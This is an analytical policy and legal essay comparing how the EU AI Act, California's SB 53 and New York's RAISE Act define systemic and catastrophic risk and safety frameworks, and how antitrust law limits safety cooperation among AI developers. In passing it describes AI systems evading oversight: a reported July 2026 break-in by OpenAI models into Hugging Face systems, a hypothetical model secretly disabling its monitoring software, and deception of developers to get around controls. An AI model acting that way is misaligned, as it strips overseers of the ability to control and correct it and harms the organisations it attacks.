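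The provider first lists risks that its model might pose to any of the five public interests in the Act's definition. It must consider research, past incidents and near misses, and information about similar models. It then examines the nature and possible sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. For each systemic risk, it describes scenarios in which the harm might occur.

The appendices to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online, guide these decisions. They repeat the Act's main conditions as "essential characteristics". A risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread through the value chain. The appendices also name features that contribute to a systemic risk, such as speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm.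 They list possible sources of risk, ranging from a model's ability to evade oversight to its number of users.

Two careful companies could follow the Code's process and disagree about the same risk, such as teenagers becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The Code gives public mental health as an example of what providers should consider, so this risk belongs on the initial list. The provider must then ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Weaker chatbots can also encourage dependence, which suggests it is not. But a provider might conclude the opposite if tests showed that its newest model was far better at keeping unhappy users talking.

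For four risks the Code removes this discretion. A provider that signs it must treat them as systemic risks whatever its own analysis suggests.

| Specified risk | What the Code covers | Closest route in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level assistance with such weapons |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Evading the control of the developer or user |
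| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Cyberattack by an unsupervised model |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | None |

The Code's weapons entry covers the risk that a model makes an attack significantly easier for malicious people or significantly increases the damage they can do. Simple troubleshooting for an amateur could therefore count. This wording avoids the ambiguity of the American phrase "expert-level assistance". The entry also covers accidents, such as a leak from a laboratory where a model helped design a pathogen.

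The Code's entry on harmful manipulation could cover a model that persuaded large numbers of people to injure themselves, a harm the American lists do not cover. It is also the only one of the four entries that mentions fundamental rights. The Code leaves discrimination, privacy and environmental damage to the provider's own analysis.

The four risks are therefore narrower than the Act's definition. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the Commission's summary of what providers of the most advanced models must address. Alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control, the summary includes threats to fundamental rights, which are not among the four. If the meaning of the Code's lists is unclear, the Code refers readers to the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. A contract between rivals that used the term "systemic risk" would need to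 state whether it meant the Act's definition or only the four risks.

The drafters' decision to have providers screen risks was controversial. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the Commission's vice-president for technology while the Code was still a draft, argues that the drafters had confused the criteria for classifying models with the risks that providers must assess. On this view, a classified model's risks are significant by definition, so providers should not screen them again for severity. This reading would make providers' duties much broader, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which includes both the link to high-impact capabilities and the significant impact in its definition of systemic risk. The final Code kept the screening.

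### How the definition differs from the American ones

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or injuries and no minimum property loss. The Act's separate definition of a "serious incident" sets no minimum either, and one death can be enough. The harm in a systemic risk also does not have to come from a single incident. Forty thefts over a year could count together if their combined effect on the market was significant.

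The EU also protects interests that the American definitions leave out. Suppose a political group used a model to send millions of voters in several countries personalised lies about where and when to vote. This would not be a catastrophic risk under California or New York law, because nobody would die and no property would be lost. It could be a systemic risk under EU law because of its effect on democratic rights, and it closely matches the Code's description of harmful manipulation.

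The EU definition has no equivalent of the American exclusions for cyberattacks that people supervise and information that is already public. A provider could still argue that public information is irrelevant to systemic risk, because a danger anyone can learn about from a library is not specific to advanced models.

The gang's $2 billion cyberattack on electricity companies falls outside both current American definitions, but it would fit the Code's description of cyber offence, because enabling a large and sophisticated attack is enough even if people direct every stage. The remaining doubt is whether it meets the Act's requirement of a significant impact on the Union market, since the victims are in California. However, a model that can guide this attack could presumably guide the same attack in Europe.

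### The charge of ambiguity and the drafters' answer

Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, has asked whether companies will exploit the definition's vagueness. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises his argument, which appeared in the *Journal of Internet Law* in 2025. The definition refers to "high-impact" capabilities and to a "significant impact" on the market, and this repetition makes it unclear where a risk must come from and how far its effects must extend. Karathanasis compared the Code's categories with factors such as market impact, social impact and propagation. The worry is that a provider could admit that a risk is significant but argue that it is not systemic, or that it fits none of the Code's categories.

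The summary lists discrimination among those categories, so Karathanasis was probably assessing an earlier draft. The final Code reduces the problem for the four specified risks, because a provider that signs it cannot choose a definition that excludes them. The criticism still applies to all other risks, as the example of the dependent teenagers shows. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* similarly objects that the Act treats systemic risk as a settled concept when experts still dispute its meaning.

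Vague wording can also help the regulator. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) point out in *The AI Act's GPAI Code* that the Commission may give a code of practice "general validity", which the Act does not define. They compare this with German labour law, under which the state can extend an agreement between some employers and unions to a whole industry. If the phrase means something similar here, the Commission could make the list of four risks binding on companies that never signed the Code.

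European methods of interpretation also limit how far a company can exploit loose wording. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on who inside a company should manage systemic risk, interprets the Code by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. The same approach to "systemic risk" would count against a provider whose reading left an obvious danger unmanaged. Providers still would not know in advance how large a market impact must be to qualify.

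The Code's drafters gave a partial answer in a statement written for the Code's publication in July 2025, though it does not mention Karathanasis. The Future of Life Institute publishes the statement with the chapter. The drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because they regard the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, could then discuss doubtful cases with each provider. The drafters warned that the computing threshold might soon make this impractical, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold, create a fast way to contest it, and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

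This answer limits who must apply the definition more than it clarifies the definition itself. A company plainly at the frontier would still have to decide whether an impact is significant. The drafters' proposal on enforcement would help clarify the definition's link to advanced capabilities. But it would also strengthen a provider's argument that a danger stops being systemic once weaker models pose it too.

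### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The Commission has not yet raised the threshold. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 EU law, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's copy of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure of 10²⁵. In a published Q&A, the Commission says it may change the figure or add other thresholds so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models.

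A company that reads the definition too narrowly risks a fine. Under enforcement powers that took effect in August 2026, the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about how they meet their extra duties.

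The AI Office still seems to prefer discussion. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office, in its answers to frequent questions, expects to continue technical talks with companies and to use its formal powers when those talks are insufficient. The meaning of "significant" may therefore develop in private for some time before a court rules on it. That would help the companies involved, but outsiders who want to borrow the definition would learn little from the talks.

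An incident in July 2026 raised the question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume that such models are outside the Act. Article 3 excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which favors companies whose models never go on sale. However, the European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run and expects providers to assess systemic risks from then on.

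Even if the Act covers an internal model, the definition of systemic risk fits it poorly. Such a model has no customers, so its impact on the market would have to come from the harm it does rather than from its reach. It also has no ordinary value chain through which a risk could spread. The Code's description of loss of control still covers a research model that its developer can no longer shut down, even if it was never sold.

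## What the laws mean by a safety protocol

None of these instruments defines "safety" or "safety research". SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act each have a list of defined terms, but neither expression is included. The EU AI Act defines a "safety component" of a product, but not safety itself. The closest thing to a definition is a non-exhaustive list of example "safety mitigations" in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025). The examples include filtering the training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it first to vetted users.

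The American laws mention research mainly in other contexts. The final RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State when they do academic research on AI models, whether or not it concerns safety. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, partly to support research. Neither law distinguishes safety research from research that makes a model more capable. The two would be hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can both prevent accidents and attract customers.

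The laws define a document in which the developer explains how it controls the most serious risks. They also list the activities the document must cover, and a lawyer could treat that list as the legal meaning of safety work.

### Protocols and frameworks

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Safety and Security Framework |
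| Deadline | Before training | Before deployment | None tied to a particular model | At least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
| Standard | Reasonable care | Protections that appropriately reduce the risk | None beyond covering ten topics | State of the art |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | None | Developer describes its use of third parties | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
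| Readers | Public, with redactions; Attorney General in full on request | Public, with redactions; state authorities almost in full on request | Public, with redactions | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary |

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required a protocol specifying that nobody could train, operate or possess the model, or give outsiders access to it, without complying. The protocol also had to be precise enough for an outsider to check compliance, and to describe when the developer would shut the model down. The June 2025 RAISE text published by the New York State Senate was shorter, requiring the protocol to describe protections, cybersecurity and testing, and to name the senior staff responsible.

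SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The definitions in the older texts began with almost the same words but also set requirements for quality. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments turned the protocols into frameworks and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer that thinks the danger is slight can therefore write a lenient framework and comply with the law by following it.

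New York's final wording is slightly stricter than California's. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A sentence announcing a "risk-based approach" to dangerous capabilities might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

A large developer that breaks its published framework violates state law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so. The same rule would apply to joint safety work. If a framework promised that a rival would test every new model, the developer would have to arrange those tests until it changed the framework and published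 its reasons. But this duty would come from the company's own promise, so it would be little evidence of what legislators wanted rivals to do together.

The EU has stricter requirements for what a framework contains. A provider that signs the Code must set risk tiers based on what a model can do and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The provider still chooses the criteria, but it must justify them. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its approval. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for providers.

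### Research, security and business decisions

SB 53 lists ten topics that every framework must address, and the final RAISE Act repeats them. The topics involve quite different kinds of work, though neither law groups them.

| Topic | Main kind of work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorporating standards and industry-consensus best practices | Standard-setting | Choosing which published tests to adopt |
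| Defining and assessing capability thresholds | Research | Measuring how much a model helps a novice make a weapon |
| Applying mitigations | Research and product design | Building a filter for weapons questions |
| Reviewing assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Business decision | Deciding whether the filter is good enough to launch |
| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Research | Giving outside scientists access to a model |
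| Updating the framework | Governance | Deciding which changes to a model require new disclosures |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | Security | Preventing theft by employees or hackers |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Security | Detecting and stopping a model that has escaped |
| Internal governance | Business organisation | Deciding who can overrule a product team |
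| Managing risks from internal use | Research and business decision | Testing whether a model evades oversight, and limiting how staff use it |

The model weights in this list are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so protecting them is ordinary security work, and customers would hardly notice if two rivals used the same safeguards. Measuring dangerous capabilities also has fairly little to do with competition, although the results may reveal how good an unreleased product is.

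Mitigations are harder to classify. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may stop a terrorist but also block a vaccine researcher, who can then try a competitor's model. If all the leading companies agreed to use the same filter, the researcher could not get an answer from any of their models. The EU Code addresses part of this problem by encouraging methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

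The review before release is the topic most closely related to competition. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the review of assessments and mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy". The requirement concerns the review, not the decision itself, but the two are difficult to separate because a developer that finds its safeguards inadequate will usually have to delay release. An antitrust exemption for "work under a frontier AI framework" would therefore give companies an argument that it covered coordinated delay. A drafter could avoid this by limiting the exemption to some of the topics, such as thresholds, security and incident response.

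The EU Code would give companies a better argument. When a provider finds a risk unacceptable, its options include keeping the model off the market, restricting its sale or withdrawing it. The Code also counts gradual release as a safety mitigation. These provisions concern what one provider does with its own model, but an exemption for joint "mitigation", as the Code uses the term, would also cover companies jointly holding back products.

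### Provisions that involve other developers

Neither California nor New York defines the "industry-consensus best practices" that a framework must address. The EU Code defines a best practice as one "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best way to assess and mitigate such risks. Under that definition, the providers' opinion determines what counts as a best practice, even if most outside scientists disagree.

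SB 1047 gave less weight to the industry's view. It required a developer to consider industry best practices together with guidance from government bodies and reputable standard-setting organisations. However, in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. This would have rewarded a developer for doing better than its rivals, but it would also have given all of them a reason to settle on the same modest protocol, because none would then look inferior. SB 53 does not include this comparison.

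The provisions on third-party assessment could also lead rivals to work together. SB 53 does not define "third party" or require independence, so competitors qualify, as do universities. The law probably does not require outside testing, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the disclosure as covering "whether third parties are involved". In the EU, a provider that signs the Code must have independent external evaluators test its model, unless the model resembles one already known to be safe or the provider cannot find anyone qualified. Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider, which must not control their conclusions.

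A rival could meet that test of independence, because the test concerns dependence, not competition. But an evaluator may need a version of the model with few safeguards, or a record of the model's reasoning. The Code requires evaluators who see commercially confidential information to agree to protect it. That would stop a rival's engineers from publishing what they learned, but they would still know it when they returned to their own work.

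Both current American laws make such tests easier in one respect. They require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but their definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Anthropic could therefore let OpenAI test an unreleased model without first publishing a report on it, though the exclusion only postpones that duty until Anthropic deploys the model.

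The June 2025 RAISE text had a broader exclusion, which also covered access for evaluating "other frontier models". This matters because developers can use one model to test another. Suppose Anthropic lent OpenAI an unreleased model to search for dangerous behaviour in one of OpenAI's own models. The loan would not have counted as deployment under the June text, but it arguably does under the current laws, because OpenAI would be evaluating its own model rather than the borrowed one. Anthropic might then have to publish a transparency report before making the loan.

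Both RAISE texts define "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", as SB 1047 did. SB 53 uses the word without defining it. The RAISE definition determines only who must obey the Act and is not an approval of joint projects. It is probably meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by training a model through a jointly owned business. But a new venture owned equally by four rivals, with none of them in control, might still fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, which counts affiliates only if they are linked by control.

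### Cooperation in the EU Code

The EU Code encourages cooperation more openly than any of the American texts. In one of its recitals, or introductory statements of principle, providers "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", for example through sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure. The recital also mentions agreements to share information about systemic risk, if they protect sensitive information and comply with EU law. EU law includes Article 101, so the recital does not settle whether a particular agreement is lawful. It is also unclear whether the sentence about agreements concerns rivals, because the sentence before it is about civil society, licensees and businesses that build on the model.

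The Code is more specific about forecasting. A provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. It may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". A pooled forecast could be more accurate than one company's, and could warn governments of a danger that several companies were about to reach. But rivals could also use these estimates to infer when a company expects to have better products to sell. They could reduce this problem by sending their estimates to an independent body that returned only an average. The word "aggregate" suggests the drafters had something similar in mind, although it may apply only to "forecasts".

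The Code also allows a provider to rely on a safety assessment of another model, in principle even a competitor's. A provider can treat its own model as "similarly safe or safer" if the model scores no higher than a reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for its model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have completed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. If these conditions are met, the provider can skip some duties, including external evaluation.

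In practice, the reference model will rarely belong to a close rival. The provider needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes that a provider has this visibility into its own models, but into other models only when it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A start-up might obtain enough information from a developer that publishes its weights and detailed documentation. Two leading companies with closed models would have to exchange their most valuable secrets, which would harm them far more than an external evaluation and raise antitrust concerns.

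### Critical safety incidents and who learns of them

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. The term covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises, and death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

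SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text covered more near misses. Under both, theft of the weights could be a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 was amended to limit certain categories of incident to actual harm, a change the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among those that addressed opponents' objections. As a result, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of California's most capable model, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53.

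The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed this weakness. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Senator Wiener considered this a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The EU Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which count even if they cause no injury. A provider must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

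Incident reports go to governments, not to other developers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) or the Attorney General can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's new office can pass them to other government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Cal OES also receives summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally, as its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries.

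A rival would learn about an incident mainly from the states' annual reports, which begin in 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York. The reports contain anonymised, combined information and leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Suppose a developer discovers in February 2027 that its model has been secretly disabling the software that monitors it. A rival training a similar model might read an anonymised summary of the incident in 2028, long after a warning would have been most useful.

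For antitrust purposes, a company's report to a state is a communication with a government and requires no agreement with a competitor. If two developers sent each other copies of their reports, that would be a separate exchange, and the reporting duty would not justify it. The confidentiality rules would not prohibit the exchange, because they restrict what the agencies may disclose and leave a developer free to describe its own incident. But SB 53 does not set up a channel for companies to warn each other. Governments already have such a channel for cyber threats, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the Cal OES page also mentions.

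### From following a consensus to forming one

Developers could argue that a law referring to industry consensus must allow the industry to reach one. SB 53 lists "industry-consensus best practices" separately from national and international standards, so the phrase presumably covers practices that no official body has adopted. If antitrust law prevented companies from discussing tests and safeguards at all, there might be few such practices, or the largest company's practices might become the consensus by default.

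This argument overstates the duty. A developer must describe its approach to incorporating consensus practices, but it does not have to help create a consensus or find that one exists. It could comply by explaining in its framework that the industry has not agreed on a particular test. Large developers can also reach similar practices without an agreement, because each must publish its framework and can copy what it finds useful in the others' frameworks.

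California's legislators seem to have believed that this had already happened. Their findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. That history gives some support to both sides. Companies had watched and copied each other, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many had also promised together to publish frameworks. Governments organised the summit and the promises were public, so the summit only weakly supports private meetings between rivals.

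The rest of SB 53 also counts against an implied permission. When its drafters wanted compliance with one set of rules to satisfy another, they said so explicitly. For example, a developer may meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the Office of Emergency Services has designated. The drafters included no provision about agreements between competitors.

The Supreme Court rejected a related defence in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a private electrical code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted that code as law. The Court held that the governments' adoption of the code did not protect the steel companies from antitrust liability for how they had influenced it. SB 53's reference to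 consensus is a much weaker form of government adoption, so it is unlikely to protect how AI companies reach that consensus.

The provision could still help a company explain why it met its rivals. Suppose researchers from four developers compare their virology tests and publish a recommended threshold, which any company may use or ignore. Under the rule of reason, the developers could cite SB 53 as evidence that the meeting had a legitimate purpose. If they also agreed that none of them would release a model until all four had passed the test, they would be agreeing to stop competing on launch dates, even if they called the agreement a best practice.

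## The case for a statutory boundary, and the bill that would draw one

A company that meets a rival to compare virology tests can cite SB 53 in its defence, but only after someone has sued. Supporters of new legislation want Congress to name in advance the risks on which competitors may cooperate. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill from July 2026, would do this with a new list of risks instead of the definitions in the frontier AI laws.

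### Why supporters want a fixed text

A researcher who discovers a way around a model's safeguards may want to call rival companies, since the method probably works on their models too. Under the rule of reason, the legality of such a call depends on its details, so a lawyer has to review each one. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane of the Law Reform Institute, which drafts legislative proposals, argue that these reviews discourage busy researchers from even asking. Start-ups have even less time and money for them. If a statute listed the permitted subjects, a company's lawyers could approve a category of calls in advance.

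The existing ways to reduce the legal risk are slow or incomplete. Business review letters from the Department of Justice and advisory opinions from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often take months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. But as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out, the guarantee applies to people carrying out a contract, and engineers who exchange an urgent warning rarely have one. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict what the participants sell. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. New guidelines would help, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still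 sue.

Supporters also think competition can make developers less careful. A developer that spends two more months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer to wait. They could solve the problem by agreeing to wait, but antitrust law treats such agreements harshly. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. To make a pause credible, companies would need firm commitments and ways to check on each other. A plaintiff could use both to prove that an agreement existed.

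Felstead compares several designs for a pause. Purely voluntary pauses carry little antitrust risk, but no company has much reason to go first. A signed pausing agreement could fall under the per se rule. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who would test the models and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. He thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because they would then be obeying the law rather than an agreement. He sees no sign that such a statute is coming soon.

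Schnabel and Crane give examples of coordination that could also serve the government. Anthropic at first gave only trusted partners access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Restricting access also makes a model harder for foreign labs to copy. But if several American companies have equally capable models, foreign labs can copy whichever is easiest to reach, so the companies would have to restrict access together. The length of government testing raises a similar problem. A 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day review before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but none would want to do so alone.

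The frontier AI laws could strengthen this case. Elected legislators debated the definition of catastrophic risk, opponents won changes to it, and two governors signed it into law. A company that limited its joint work to catastrophic risk could therefore point to a boundary that legislators had drawn, rather than one it drew itself. SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the EU Code all cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, though under different conditions, so a company could choose joint projects that fit all three.

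However, neither Schnabel and Crane nor Felstead proposes using the terms of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act as a boundary in antitrust law, and the bill in Congress uses none of those terms. Felstead's 2025 paper mentions the AI Act only because the Act's duties raise the minimum standard for every provider. The idea of borrowing the terms is an inference from the fact that supporters want a fixed text and legislatures have already written some. The argument from democratic authority is also limited because those legislators voted on developers' duties, not on whether competitors may act together.

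### The evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation

The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), submitted for a House hearing on 4 June 2026, he asked for clear guidance on which kinds of security information antitrust law lets companies share. In testimony that Schnabel and Crane quote, he also described what the Forum's members had avoided discussing.

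The subject was distillation, the use of a stronger model to train another. It can be legitimate, but American companies accuse Chinese labs of doing it secretly and on a very large scale. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A model copied this way can have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Meserole testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. He said that, because of antitrust concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

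Much of the useful information looks commercially harmless. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested that companies share signs of suspicious accounts, the networks they use, patterns in their behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash works like a fingerprint, so a company could recognise a prompt that a rival had flagged without receiving the rival's copy of it. If companies hesitate to discuss even these subjects, antitrust law is deterring low-risk cooperation as well as the riskiest kinds.

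Meserole is well placed to know what the Forum's members have discussed there, but those members would benefit from greater legal protection. This conflict of interest is somewhat less serious because the Forum has a policy against lobbying and he told the committee that he was not advocating specific measures. Antitrust law may not be the only obstacle to cooperation. Meserole also asked for guidance on export controls, and Schnabel and Crane accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit it. A company might also prefer not to tell its rivals how much of its model someone has copied.

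The other evidence about AI companies is weaker. In a 2024 submission to a federal agency, quoted by Felstead, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on permissible safety coordination. The request shows the company was uncertain, but it does not identify a project the uncertainty prevented. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns, but these employees spoke off the record. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that antitrust fears may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only released models in 2025, but the wish to protect trade secrets would explain it just as well.

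All six members of the Forum have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole notes that it covers chemical and biological threats as well as cyber threats. The companies' lawyers therefore seem to approve some warnings while objecting to talks about a joint response. The legal reason is that companies trying to counter distillation might agree on which customers to refuse, and a plaintiff could call that a boycott.

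Fear of antitrust law can deter cooperation that would turn out to be legal. Felstead concedes that most joint testing and incident sharing might survive a lawsuit. But a company's lawyers must weigh years of litigation against a safety benefit that goes mostly to other people, so they have reason to refuse anyway. Measuring this effect would require records of projects that lawyers turned down, or evidence that sharing increased after the rules became clearer. The present evidence makes deterrence credible for distillation but does not show how common it is elsewhere. It also does not prove that a statute is necessary, since Meserole asked only for guidance.

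In 2014, the Department of Justice and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies had no obvious reason to exaggerate the reach of the laws they enforced.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The agencies responded with their 2014 statement on cyber-threat information. Congress went further twenty months later by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. An indicator might be the address of a server that spreads malicious software, and a defensive measure might be a rule that blocks the server. The exemption also applies when companies help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat to an information system.

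Schnabel and Crane think the 2015 Act made the law much clearer, though it may have changed little about what companies could lawfully do. They give no figures for sharing before and after the Act. It therefore shows that Congress can write a narrow exemption, but it is weaker evidence that an exemption increases cooperation.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 Act already covers some AI safety work, while Schnabel and Crane think it does not cover the current risks. The theft of model weights from a company's computers looks like an ordinary cyber threat, but a chatbot's advice on growing a pathogen does not, because nobody is attacking an information system.

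*With less than a month to go, House panel votes to extend* (The Record, 2025) reported that the 2015 Act would lapse at the end of September 2025 unless Congress renewed it, and that a House committee had voted 25 to 0 to extend it for ten years. In June 2026, the chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee still described the Act as a current source of authority, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

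The new AI bill has no expiry date, but it takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 Act by reference. If that Act lapsed, a court would probably apply the definitions as they stood when Congress passed the AI bill. The drafters could remove the doubt by copying the definitions into the bill.

### What the bill would permit

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, also from opposite parties, introduced H.R. 9914 in the House the same day. The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against foreign distillation. The full title of the announcement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), includes the phrase "Combat Chinese Espionage".

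The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* is broader than that. It protects two kinds of cooperation against "covered artificial intelligence security risks". One is exchanging information or assistance. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a large developer could lend a start-up computing power to test a dangerous model. The recipient must use the help for a security purpose and keep reasonable internal controls against other uses. The bill states that this protection does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

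The bill's other protection covers agreements among competitors to delay or otherwise limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. Before starting, the competitors would have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, identifying the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the delay. The notice would remain confidential, so customers might never learn of the notice. Felstead had proposed stricter conditions in 2025, suggesting that Congress permit pauses only through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

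Both kinds of cooperation must have an "exclusive purpose" of addressing covered risks, but the bill's definition lets other purposes account for an "insubstantial part" of the action. This could cause disputes, for example over distillation. Stopping distillation may protect national security, but it also protects the companies' sales, and a plaintiff could argue that protecting sales was a substantial purpose. The companies could answer that the definition refers to parts of the action and not to motives, and that everything they exchanged helped them detect distillation.

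The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. That burden protects customers against false claims of safety, but it gives company lawyers less certainty than they might expect from a fixed list of subjects. A judge may be unable to decide what the purpose was until the companies have handed over internal messages and their executives have testified.

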